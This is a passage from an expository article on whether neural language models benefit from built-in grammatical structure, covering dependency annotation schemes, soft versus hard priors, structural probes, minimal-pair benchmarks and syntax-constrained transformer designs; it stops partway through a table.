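# Built-in grammar or learning from data in neural language models: flexibility, efficiency and reliability

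## Linguistic priors and what they trade against learning from data

A neural language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, and can therefore continue a text by picking probable next words. It computes these estimates using a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the program processes a large body of text in batches, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the words that occurred. Usually the network is trained on text alone, without explicit information about grammar, such as which words are nouns or that English verbs agree with their subjects.

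Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, write that before the mid-2010s engineers put much of their effort into hand-crafted descriptions of text, based on parts of speech, word forms and sentence structure. Neural networks made most of that work unnecessary. Some designers still supply grammar, hoping for a model that learns from less text, makes fewer grammatical mistakes or lets people check its decisions. A linguistic prior is knowledge about language that designers put into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it from text. A plain language model has no linguistic prior and learns from text alone. It is the usual baseline for judging whether a prior helps.

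### Predicting the next word

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a whole text a probability by multiplying one prediction per position:

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In an invented example, a model might follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" at a probability of 0.20 and "is" at 0.05. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 1.6 if that token is "are" and 3.0 if it is "is". Training lowers the average loss over the text. Some models, such as BERT, instead predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, but the loss works in the same way.

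Most current language models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. At each position the network holds a list of numbers, its working description of the text at that point. To update the list, a component known as an attention head gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in a weighted average of what those positions hold. At "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, a head with 0.7 of its weight on "keys" brings in mostly information from "keys", and the plural can then affect the prediction. Many heads work side by side in each layer, and the layers stack. (An attention head has nothing to do with the grammatical kind of head, which comes up below.)

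This mechanism has no built-in grammar and makes every earlier position equally available. Still, some heads in ordinary models learn to attend mostly to a word's grammatical neighbours. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model predicting the word "nests", where one head may favour the adjective "ugly" and another the verb "builds".

### One sentence, two trees

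The case for structure beyond word order rests partly on ambiguity. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings but only one word order, so the difference must lie in how the words are grouped. Linguists draw these groupings as trees, which come in two main kinds.

A constituency tree analyses a sentence as phrases nested inside larger phrases. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" the nesting looks like this:

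((The keys (to (the cabinet))) (are (on (the table))))

A dependency tree links every word except the root to one other word, its head, and gives each link a label such as "subject". It does not group words into phrases. A parser is a program that assigns trees to sentences. Its output, called an automatic parse, may contain errors, whereas human annotators produce a gold parse.

The sentence about the keys is a standard test case, because the singular noun "cabinet" stands right before the verb while the plural "keys" decides the verb's form. What its dependency tree looks like depends on whose rules the annotator follows. Universal Dependencies (UD), which Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) describe as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently, had treebanks, or collections of annotated sentences, for 90 languages by the time of their paper. Under Universal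 Dependencies' *cop* guideline, the linking verb "be" does not head a clause of this type. The head is the noun, adjective or other word that the verb links to the subject, so in "Sue is in shape" both "Sue" and "is" hang from "shape". The alternative scheme of Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, makes linking verbs and prepositions heads. Applied to the example, the two schemes give these links:

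| Word | Its head in UD | Its head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | keys |
| keys | table | are |
| to | cabinet | keys |
| the | cabinet | cabinet |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| are | table | none (root) |
| on | table | are |
| the | table | table |
| table | none (root) | on |

"Keys" and "are" must agree. UD puts them two links apart, connected through "table", while SUD links them directly. Both schemes put "cabinet" three links from "are", although the two words are adjacent in the sentence. Both trees record the fact that "cabinet" is not the subject. But the distance between "keys" and "are" is a convention of the scheme, so a designer who builds a prior from trees builds in that convention too.

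UD does not make the linking verb the head because it aims to make languages comparable, and many languages leave that verb out. The Russian for "Ivan is the best dancer" is literally "Ivan best dancer", so if "be" were the head in English, the same statement would get differently shaped trees in the two languages. Gerdes and colleagues instead go by how words behave within one language, and note that the subject is generally taken to depend on the linking verb "with whom it agrees". The SUD documentation describes conversion between the schemes as nearly lossless in both directions, so neither holds much information that the other lacks.

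The choice can still matter for a model. Suppose a designer lets information travel only along dependency links. With SUD trees, the information that "keys" is plural reaches "are" in one step. With UD trees, it has to pass through "table", which a model predicting from left to right has not yet reached when it must choose between "are" and "is". Even specialists mix the conventions. When Kulmizev and Nivre explain how to test a model for dependencies, they pair "keys" with "are" under UD's subject label, although UD does not link the two words.

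*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared how well UD and SUD match the syntax that plain models had learned on their own. UD fitted better overall, and by a wide margin for Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. Basque leaned towards SUD, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference. A designer working on one language therefore has little reason to assume that the multilingual default suits it best.

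### Hard and soft priors

Any learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever beyond the data leads it to favour one of two hypotheses that fit equally well. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, illustrate this with dots on a plane. A straight line and a wavy one can both pass through every dot, so a preference for the straight line cannot come from the dots. A linguistic prior is one source of inductive bias.

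Priors differ in how much they insist. A hard prior forbids what it rules out. A soft prior makes it less likely, and data can overrule it. One formula covers the range:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × departure from the structure

"Departure" measures how far the model's internal workings stray from the tree, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. Suppose one setting of the parameters has a prediction loss of 3.00 and a departure of 0.50, while another has 3.10 and 0.10. At λ = 0 only prediction counts, so training favours the first setting and the result is a plain language model. At λ = 1 the totals are 3.50 and 3.20, so it favours the second. The two settings tie at λ = 0.25. With a moderate λ, training favours the structure but accepts a departure wherever the gain in prediction outweighs the penalty, so the prior is soft. With a very large λ, hardly any gain outweighs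 the penalty, and the prior is effectively hard. Designers who want a hard prior usually build the restriction into the network itself, for example as a rule about which earlier positions each token may draw on.

λ = 0 does not mean an absence of bias. According to Futrell and Mahowald, large flexible networks have a soft preference for simple solutions, which seems to come from the way training works. Removing the linguistic prior leaves that preference in place.

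Existing methods use this formula. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) add a term to the ordinary loss that is small when the model's internal vectors divide a phrase where the constituency tree does. For example, the tree divides "is very happy" into "is" and "very happy", not "is very" and "happy". They set the term's weight to 1 and apply the term to only some of the attention heads because they reason that most tasks need a mix of hierarchical and unconstrained computation.

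Chen and colleagues used the same form of loss on BERT, with a term for the attention between words linked in a dependency parse. Rewarding this attention throughout training improved the model early on but left it worse later. Penalising it harmed the model at both stages and kept it from acquiring the more complex grammatical abilities. A λ that is too large can therefore do damage even when the prior is correct and the model needs the structure it encodes.

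Researchers also call biases strong or weak, but a strong bias can still be soft in the terms used here. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses one of each. Its title refers to the claim that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge. The strong bias comes from training a model's attention to follow dependency parses. This prior is soft because it forbids nothing. The weak bias comes from 2,000 training steps on strings of matching brackets before any training on English.

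### Why a correct prior saves text and a wrong one costs accuracy

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate grammars, one of them true, and each informative sentence eliminates half of those that remain. A learner needs ten such sentences to identify the true grammar. If a designer rules out all but 32 candidates in advance, the learner needs only five, as long as the true grammar is among the 32. If it isn't, the learner will end up with a wrong grammar or none, no matter how many sentences it sees.

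Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a general result of which this is a cartoon. For a learner choosing among hypotheses that one could list, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ error on the training data + Δ × √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here P(h) is the weight that the prior gives to hypothesis h before any data arrive, n is the number of independent examples and Δ is the range of the error measure. If P(h) is large for the true grammar, the last term is small and fewer examples are needed for the same guarantee. More examples can make up for a small P(h), but if P(h) is zero, as under a hard prior that excludes h, log 1/P(h) is infinite and no n is large enough. Words in running text are not independent examples, so this version of the formula should not be used to calculate a corpus size, but it correctly shows that a larger P(h)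 reduces the amount of data needed.

Wilson advises preferring soft priors almost everywhere. One demonstration fits curves to data with a simple polynomial, a complex one, and a complex one with larger penalties on its more complex terms. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every amount of data and every level of complexity. In earlier work that Wilson cites, a soft preference for rotational symmetry often matched a network with the symmetry built in when the symmetry was exact, as it is for molecules, and clearly beat it when the symmetry was only approximate. None of this involved language, so the case for soft priors has to be made separately there. Grammar does look like an approximate symmetry, though. The rule that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject holds for "The keys to the cabinet are", but "A number of keys are missing" is an exception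 to this general pattern. Its main noun is the singular "number", so a hard version of the rule would force "is".

More data does not always overrule a soft prior. In Wilson's polynomial example, the penalty on the model's parameters is fixed while the evidence grows with every example, so a mistaken preference fades. Nandi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues apply their penalty to each parsed sentence, so doubling the parsed text doubles the penalty, and a mistake in the trees does not fade just because there is more data. The model can overcome it only if the evidence within such sentences outweighs the penalty's weight, λ, or if someone lowers λ. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the result of a bad bias as "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs" and makes the general point that whether a bias helps depends on how well it matches the truth.

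### Flexibility, efficiency and reliability

Flexibility is the ability to handle what the designers of the prior did not foresee, such as exceptions, new constructions and text that no parser handles well. Efficiency is the amount of text and computation that a model needs to reach a given standard. A prior can reduce one of these while increasing the other. Nandi and colleagues' model beat the plain model's best score on one grammar test with half the training text, but each training step took about 25% longer, so it needed 62.5% of the plain model's training time rather than 50%, plus the time spent parsing the text.

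Reliability means being right on unfamiliar input and being open to checking, and the second is harder to establish. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (Shen, 2022) starts from the view that linguistics and symbolic methods still have strengths in "reasoning, interpretability and reliability". A parse tree attached to a model's decision explains it faithfully only if the tree shows what produced the decision. Many people expect such a tree to make the decision easier to inspect, but a plausible tree that the model did not use would mislead the person checking.

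The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 0.05 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time among 20 equally likely options. Perplexity reflects everything that makes text predictable, and grammar is a small part of that. According to figures Futrell and Mahowald quote, GPT-2, a 2019 model, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the words in the first string are more common.

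Minimal pairs get round this. They are two sentences that differ in one detail, of which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Topic and vocabulary are the same, so the tester can ask whether

p(are | The keys to the cabinet) > p(is | The keys to the cabinet)

A careful test of subject-verb agreement includes both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", because a model that favoured "are" regardless of the subject would pass the first.

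BLiMP is an automatically generated set of such pairs for English, with 1,000 for each of 67 patterns across 12 grammatical phenomena. Guessing scores 50%. SG (syntactic generalization) uses controlled comparisons, often among four versions of a sentence, to check whether the model's probabilities rise and fall as grammar predicts. For instance, a full stop should be less probable after "As the doctor studied the textbook" than after "The doctor studied the textbook". Neither test measures only grammar. Futrell and Mahowald note that a model that only counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP.

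Whether built-in structure helps a language model can depend on the measure, because perplexity and grammar scores can disagree. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models of 100 million parameters trained on BBC news. Syntactic language models predict a grammatical structure along with the words. One of them had a worse perplexity than the plain model (16.4 against 15.4) but a higher score on the grammar benchmark BLiMP (83.3% against 70.8%).

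### The opposing positions

Shortly before transformers took over, Dyer's talk *Should Neural Network Architecture Reflect Linguistic Structure?* (2017) explored the hypothesis that conventional networks are "incorrectly biased" for learning to generalise as language requires, and that architectures should reflect hierarchical structure. One network it described generates a sentence together with its phrase structure, and did better at generating language than models without such structure. Another system worked out its own trees while learning a task. Those trees looked quite unlike traditional analyses, but the system still outperformed one that used trees from a treebank. Dyer's results support hierarchy more than they support the particular trees that linguists draw.

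The opposite view is that the success of models without built-in linguistic structure has made such structure unnecessary. Futrell and Mahowald report that this view is widespread among engineers, some of whom hold that linguistic theory was useless or worse for building systems that use language. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, supply some of the best evidence for it. They trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject and verb were always adjacent, so the models could have learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is", in which the verb agrees with its subject, "key". This shows that a network can generalise hierarchically without having hierarchy built in. It leaves open whether built-in hierarchy would let a network do so with less text, or make its errors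 easier to find.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models learn real grammatical structure and that linguistic theory remains the best account of that structure. They reject both engineers' dismissal of linguistics and linguists' dismissal of language models as irrelevant to language. They are lukewarm about built-in structure, which makes learning "somewhat more sample efficient" but leaves models needing far more text than a child does. They see no evidence that grammar is the main thing models lack, and they favor flexible learners with soft, general biases.

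Not everyone accepts this as a middle position. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), replying to 25 commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote critics who consider their centrism "an illusion" and read them as siding with those who would do away with linguistic theory. That charge seems unfair as a claim about the science of language, since Futrell and Mahowald say repeatedly that models do not replace theory. But the critics have a point about model design, because someone who followed the 2025 article would build in very little grammar.

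The largest comparison so far partly supports that advice. At one billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' best syntactic model no longer had a clear advantage on general tasks over a plain model with a similar amount of extra computation, though syntactic models still did better on tests of grammar.

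## Finding out what a model learns about grammar from text alone

A linguistic prior only helps with grammar that the model would otherwise get wrong, so before choosing one, a builder should find out how much grammar a plain language model learns without it. The builder can score minimal pairs, train a probe (a small model for predicting syntax trees from the main model's internal states), or change those states and see whether the predictions change.

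### What each method can show

Minimal pairs measure behaviour, so the tester needs no theory of how the model stores grammar. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives this as the advantage of such tests. Their weakness is that a model can answer correctly without having learned the grammatical rule. It may choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because "keys" and "are" often occur together, and then fail on nouns it has rarely seen. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, note that accuracy on agreement often drops for rare or invented words. Minimal pairs also cover only the constructions that someone thought to include.

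Probes examine what Kulmizev and Nivre call representation, the vectors that the network computes on its way to a prediction, rather than its output. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract, but the model may not use it. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the information in some other form.

Intervening on a model's components comes closest to showing what produces its predictions. Graichen and colleagues describe a study of the model Gemma 2B in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà located components involved in subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. When they pushed those components' Spanish activations towards the English ones, the model switched the number of the Spanish verb. This result may not extend beyond the components and sentences tested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on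 Unseen Data?* (2025), switching off certain attention heads barely changed accuracy on inputs like those in training but tended to lower it on unfamiliar kinds, so testing only familiar inputs would have made those heads appear to have little effect.

### The structural probe

In 2019 researchers knew that the vectors inside language models held some grammatical information, but not whether they held whole syntax trees. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested this in ELMo and BERT, two models trained without syntax trees.

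They took newspaper sentences with gold parses and ran each one through the model without changing its parameters. At any chosen layer this gives one vector h per word. Much of what the vector holds has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe learns a matrix B that strengthens the directions carrying tree information and plays down the rest. The probe's distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

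Training adjusts only B. It minimises the average of |links(i, j) − d(i, j)| over all pairs of words in each sentence, where links(i, j) is the number of links between the two words in the gold parse.

Squaring the distances in the formula lets them match the number of links between words exactly. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" is one link from "vanished" and one from "cabinet", and "cabinet" is two links from "vanished". Suppose B puts "keys" at the point (0, 0), "vanished" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (0, 1). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, the same as the numbers of links, whereas the plain distances are 1, 1 and 1.41. Any tree fits in this way if each link is a step of length one at right angles to all the others. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances also worked better in practice.

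For a new sentence, the tester computes the distance between each pair of words and connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. In the example, this links "keys" to "vanished" and to "cabinet", even though "cabinet" and "vanished" are next to each other. The score is the percentage of gold links that this tree contains, ignoring their direction. A second probe of the same design estimates each word's depth in the tree, which the tester uses to identify the head of each link.

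The best layer of BERT's larger version scored 82.5%, while linking each word to the next scored 48.9%. A more informative baseline, a network with ELMo's design but random parameters, scored 59.8%, against 77.0% for the trained ELMo. Much of a probe's score can therefore come from word identity and position, and only the last 17 points came from what ELMo had learned. The tree information also fit in few dimensions. The vectors had 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but allowing B more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

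Hewitt and Manning deliberately kept the probe simple. They write that a deep network would almost certainly have scored higher, but it might have learned to parse by itself instead of revealing what the model had learned. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) addressed the opposite concern, that a linear map is too restrictive. There is no sharp line between the two concerns. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), a probe differs from a dependency parser mainly in the researcher's intent.

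### Where probes fail

A probe's average score on ordinary text doesn't show which syntactic links it misses. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on BERT, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, then tested the probes on human-annotated web text and on 80,000 sentences they had generated to vary one factor at a time.

The probes' accuracy fell most with the distance between linked words and with depth in the tree. Some test sentences had only adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to separate the effect of distance from that of distracting nouns. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the web text, when the head of a link lay ten levels down the tree, the probes did no better than the raw vectors without any trained probe.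 Nouns between subject and verb also lowered accuracy. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to attach "moves" to "cat". How predictable the words were made little difference, which suggests that the probes pick up more than familiar word combinations.

Probes become less accurate on long and deep links, where a builder would most like to know whether the model needs built-in grammar. The probes themselves cause some of this loss. A variant that also learns the direction and label of each link lost accuracy more slowly with distance, although it used the same internal states, so the model must hold some long-distance information that the simpler probe missed.

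### Readable trees and correct grammar

If probe scores measured how much grammar a model can use, models whose syntax trees probes recover more accurately should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 openly available models of up to eight billion parameters. For each model, they trained three kinds of syntax probe on parsed newspaper text and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They then fitted a line predicting a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score.

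They also trained a control probe, because models with better internal states in general might do well on both measures, creating a correlation unrelated to syntax. The control probe had to recover similarity of meaning between words of the same part of speech, as measured by older word vectors that ignore context. If it predicts grammar scores as well as a syntax probe does, the syntax probe's success is weak evidence about syntax.

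The probe results hardly predicted how well models did on tests of grammar. With the structural probe, models that scored ten points higher on tree recovery scored on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. This slope was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.117), and the probe accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. The probe that also predicts which word is the head had a slope of 0.0. For subject-verb agreement, where trees ought to matter most, the slope was slightly negative and again not significant. Only the agreement of words like "themselves" with what they refer to gave a significant result, for two of the three probes. But the control probe predicted scores on irregular word forms, which it should not have been able to do, so an isolated correlation like this may be an accident.

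Agarwal and colleagues then compared the probe's results with the model's choices on individual sentences. In hard tests of agreement and of questions, they checked whether the probe had found the one link that determines the right answer, such as the link from subject to verb, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence of the pair. In three of the four tests, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about what chance would produce if the probe and the model were each right half the time.

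These results don't rule out that models use their internal trees. All 32 models may hold enough tree information but differ in how well they use it, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test this by intervening on the states. In earlier work that they review, Tucker, Qian and Levy did intervene, altering the information that a probe had identified. This could shift a model's behaviour in the expected direction, but the effect was not robust across models or probes. The results from Agarwal and colleagues still give model builders fairly firm evidence that a higher probe score is not a reason to expect fewer grammatical mistakes.

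The research as a whole has the same weakness. Graichen and colleagues collected 337 articles on syntax in transformers, with 3,074 results, up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of the 140 studies that examined internal mechanisms, 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Journals and conferences favour positive findings, so the true rates may be lower. Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and 69% of the articles covered only English.

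The review's behavioural results are more useful to a builder than its probing results because they vary more. In the BLiMP scores it gathered, the median model got more than 85% of agreement pairs right, but less than 75% in areas that involve both grammar and meaning, such as quantifiers and words like "ever" that need a negative context. Outside the benchmarks, the review covers 113 languages and sorts them by how many language-processing resources exist for them. Accuracy was about seven points higher with each step up this scale. Probing studies reported success about as often for grammatical phenomena where models do poorly on behavioural tests as for those where they do well.

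A probe can also miss structure that a model represents because its designer looked for too little. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) compared the questions "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" Universal Dependencies (UD) puts "him" or "he" one link from the verb for eating in all three. Yet in all 13 models they tested, from one to 27 billion parameters, the probe distance between those two words was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third. The probe was trained only on UD trees, so the difference must come from the models' internal states.

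Chen and Chin then used activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the state from a different input. They swapped the state at the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. In eight of the 13 models, this moved the distance between the person and the eating verb in one direction and the distance between "what" and the person in the other, as a theory of clause boundaries predicts. The differences between the questions were modest, at around 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. Chen and Chin showed that the states affect later states, but not whether the models' behaviour relies on these states. If it does, a builder who supplies UD trees may be giving the model a coarser analysis than it already has.

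### Rules based on structure or on word order

The methods so far examine a finished model. Researchers also test which rule a network learns when its training data fit two. The standard case is turning English statements into questions. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", a network could move either the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb like "does") or the main clause's auxiliary, which are the same word here. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Experimenters leave questions where the rules differ out of training, then test which auxiliary the network puts first in them.

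In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) ran this test on recurrent networks, which preceded transformers and read a sentence one word at a time. They added a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, in which the verb can agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. The training data again fit both rules. A network that generally favors structural rules should follow them in both tasks. Some ordinary networks followed the structural rule for questions, but every one of them made the verb agree with the nearest noun in the tense task. One design put the correct auxiliary first anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time, depending only on the random numbers that set its starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

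Only a network whose computations followed the correct constituency tree relied on structure in both tasks. McCoy and colleagues then tested the effects of the network's shape and the information in the trees separately. They gave the ordinary network a linearised tree, with brackets written among the words. They gave the tree-shaped network a trivial tree that always branched to the right and so carried no grammatical information.

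| Network | Trees supplied | Structural rule, questions | Structural rule, tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | None | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word | Correct, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped | Trivial | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped | Correct | 99% | 94% |

Neither ingredient was enough on its own. The bias was still a soft prior that data could override. When the training data clearly supported the word-order rule, the tree-shaped network learned that rule perfectly for questions. The setting also favored the tree-shaped network by giving it the correct trees for both the statement and the question, whereas a language model in use has no tree for a sentence it hasn't written yet.

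McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need built-in structure to generalise as people do, at least when it learns from text alone. Ahuja and colleagues showed that this need depends on what the network is trained to predict. McCoy's networks learned to produce an output from an input, and the loss counted only the output. In the walrus example, the statement and question together have 21 tokens, including a marker indicating that the output should be a question. With McCoy's training method, the loss counts only the last ten tokens. In language modelling, it counts all 21, so the network also has to predict the statement.

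Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers with five objectives on five tasks, including question formation in English and German. Only language modelling gave strong structural generalisation on all five tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75% over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. Changing the size and shape of the network did not bring any other objective up to that average. The closest, at 60%, was a variant that uses the same kind of network to predict the output from left to right but leaves the input out of the loss. This variant could match full language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, so the loss does not always need to include every token. They also found that recurrent networks generalised by structure on questions once language modelling was the objective, which largely rules out the architecture as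 the explanation for the earlier failures.

Predicting the statement can affect the choice of auxiliary in the question because a network that must predict every word also has to capture which verbs go with which subjects and where a clause such as "who doesn't sing" can appear. Phrases describe these patterns compactly, since the same kind of phrase appears in several positions. Once the network has something like phrases, the structural rule adds little complexity. If only the auxiliary mattered, moving the first one would be the simpler rule.

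To test this explanation, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars of both kinds for a simple agreement task and compared them using Bayes' rule:

log P(grammar | text) = log P(text | grammar) + log P(grammar) + constant

The first term on the right rewards fit to the text and the second rewards simplicity. Transformers generalised by structure where the phrase-based grammar had the higher total, but not in a case where the word-order grammar did. This is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, but it held for the failure as well as the successes.

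The word-order rule remained in the network after the structural rule took over. Ahuja and colleagues examined a model that, partway through training, chose the correct auxiliary only 30% of the time. By switching off selected attention heads, they found one part of the network that chose correctly 100% of the time and another that always followed word order. They could still find both parts for most of the rest of training. But when they added 10,000 examples consistent only with the structural rule to the original 100,000, the full model soon generalised perfectly and they could no longer find a part that followed word order. McCoy and colleagues had needed trees to get a model to generalise by the structural rule.

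Results from natural text are less encouraging. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, removed from English Wikipedia the sentences that help to tell the two agreement rules apart, such as those with another noun between subject and verb. They trained a small model on two successive batches of the remaining text, 50 million tokens each. The model scored 56.0% on minimal pairs with distracting nouns, where guessing gives 50%. When half of the first batch consisted of the kind of sentence they had removed, it scored 61.5%. At this scale, language modelling by itself produces only a weak preference for structure, and learning the structural rule depends heavily on evidence in the text. Ordinary text contains such evidence, but the amount a child encounters may hold too little.

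Evidence from another language helped less. When the first batch was in German, Russian or Japanese, including the informative sentences raised the English score by only 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. Training first on a language with plenty of text may therefore not help a model much in learning agreement in a language with little text.

### When to stop and when to go on

The decision whether to add trees to a model should rest on minimal pairs in the target language that use the constructions and kind of text the model will have to handle. The pairs should include long distances between related words, distracting nouns and rare words. Suppose a plain model gets 97% of agreement pairs right when subject and verb are adjacent and 96% when three nouns come between them. Better grammar is then not a reason to add trees, even if the model scores poorly on a probe. Wanting trees that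 people can inspect is a separate reason to add them. A tree recovered by a probe is a doubtful substitute, because the model may not have used it.

If the second figure were 70%, a prior might help, but the builder should try simpler remedies first. The first is to repeat the training with different random starting points, because a single run can be badly misleading. The next is to add text in which only the structural rule works, as Ahuja and colleagues did, or to train for longer, since their models often mastered the familiar sentences well before they generalised. If the gap remains across several runs after these changes, trying a prior is justified.

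The gap must also be one that parse trees can fill. A parse shows which noun is the subject of a distant verb. It also shows where "not" stands in relation to "ever", but not that "ever" needs a negative word in that position, so parses may do little for a model that handles such words poorly. Languages with few resources have the most room for improvement, but the same lack of resources often leaves them with poor parsers or none.

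## Choosing where grammatical structure enters the model and how tightly it binds

A developer who has found a weakness that parse trees could address must then decide whether to add them to the text, the attention mechanism or only the training loss. A design binds the model more tightly if the model has to commit to a structure as it produces each word, and if that structure prevents it from using certain earlier words. The designs below run from tightest to loosest, starting with those that have both properties and ending with models that receive no trees and have to learn a structure without them.

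### Hiding the inside of a finished phrase

Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, built a syntactic language model that predicts a linearised tree, with an opening and a closing symbol for each phrase. The sentence about the keys begins like this, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase:

(S (NP The keys (PP to (NP the cabinet NP) PP) NP) (VP are …

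A structural attention mask then uses the symbols to decide which earlier positions the model may draw on. The algorithm keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end:

1. At a word or an opening symbol, the position joins the stack. The model draws on everything in the stack and predicts the next symbol.
2. At a closing symbol, the model draws only on the phrase it has just finished and composes the parts into one vector, a summary of the phrase. The summary replaces the parts in the stack.
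3. A second copy of the closing symbol draws on the whole stack and predicts what comes next.

The second copy is there because a position can apply only one of the two attention rules. In the table, ⟨ ⟩ marks a summary.

| Last symbol read | What later positions can draw on |
|---|---|
| cabinet | (S, (NP, The, keys, (PP, to, (NP, the, cabinet |
| NP) | (S, (NP, The, keys, (PP, to, ⟨the cabinet⟩ |
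| PP) | (S, (NP, The, keys, ⟨to the cabinet⟩ |
| NP) | (S, ⟨The keys to the cabinet⟩ |
| (VP | (S, ⟨The keys to the cabinet⟩, (VP |

When the model predicts "are", it can draw on three positions, none of which is a word, while a plain language model could draw on all five words. Any information about "keys" or "cabinet" has to reach this model through the summary of the subject.

The number of "keys" can affect the prediction of the verb in an earlier layer than the number of "cabinet" can. In each layer, a position takes in other positions' outputs from the layer below. "Keys" is a direct part of the subject, so its number can enter the subject's summary in the first layer and affect the prediction of the verb in the second. The number of "cabinet" must first pass through the summaries of "the cabinet" and "to the cabinet", so it can affect the prediction only in the fourth layer. The mask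 therefore favours the correct noun, even though it contains no rule of agreement.

This also means that the mask, though a hard prior, blocks a route for information rather than a grammatical outcome. In "A number of keys are missing", the subject's summary can still include the plural of "keys" if training rewards that, so the model can learn the exception. But the model cannot go back to the exact words of a finished phrase. Sartran and colleagues found that this interferes with copying words from earlier text. Their model also did worse than a plain one on whole documents, where it keeps only a summary of each past sentence.

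Designers can relax the mask in stages. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared many models that compose phrases from the bottom up. One variant still composes a summary at each closing symbol but also lets later positions draw on the original words. Wang and colleagues cite this variant as consistently better than the full mask. They also tried applying the full mask to half of the attention heads and leaving the rest unrestricted.

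### The same method with dependency links

*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) adapts the method to dependency trees. It replaces the phrase symbols with two link symbols. LEFTARC makes the last word in the stack the head of the word before it, and RIGHTARC does the reverse. At a link symbol, the model uses only those two words to compose a new vector for the head, which replaces both in the stack. At a second copy of the symbol, the model then predicts what comes next, as before.

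The table below shows how the stack develops with the example's SUD tree, in which "keys" depends on "are". A plus sign marks a word that has absorbed at least one dependent. The table omits a root marker that stays at the bottom of the stack throughout.

| Symbols produced | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| The, keys | The, keys |
| LEFTARC | keys+ |
| to, the, cabinet | keys+, to, the, cabinet |
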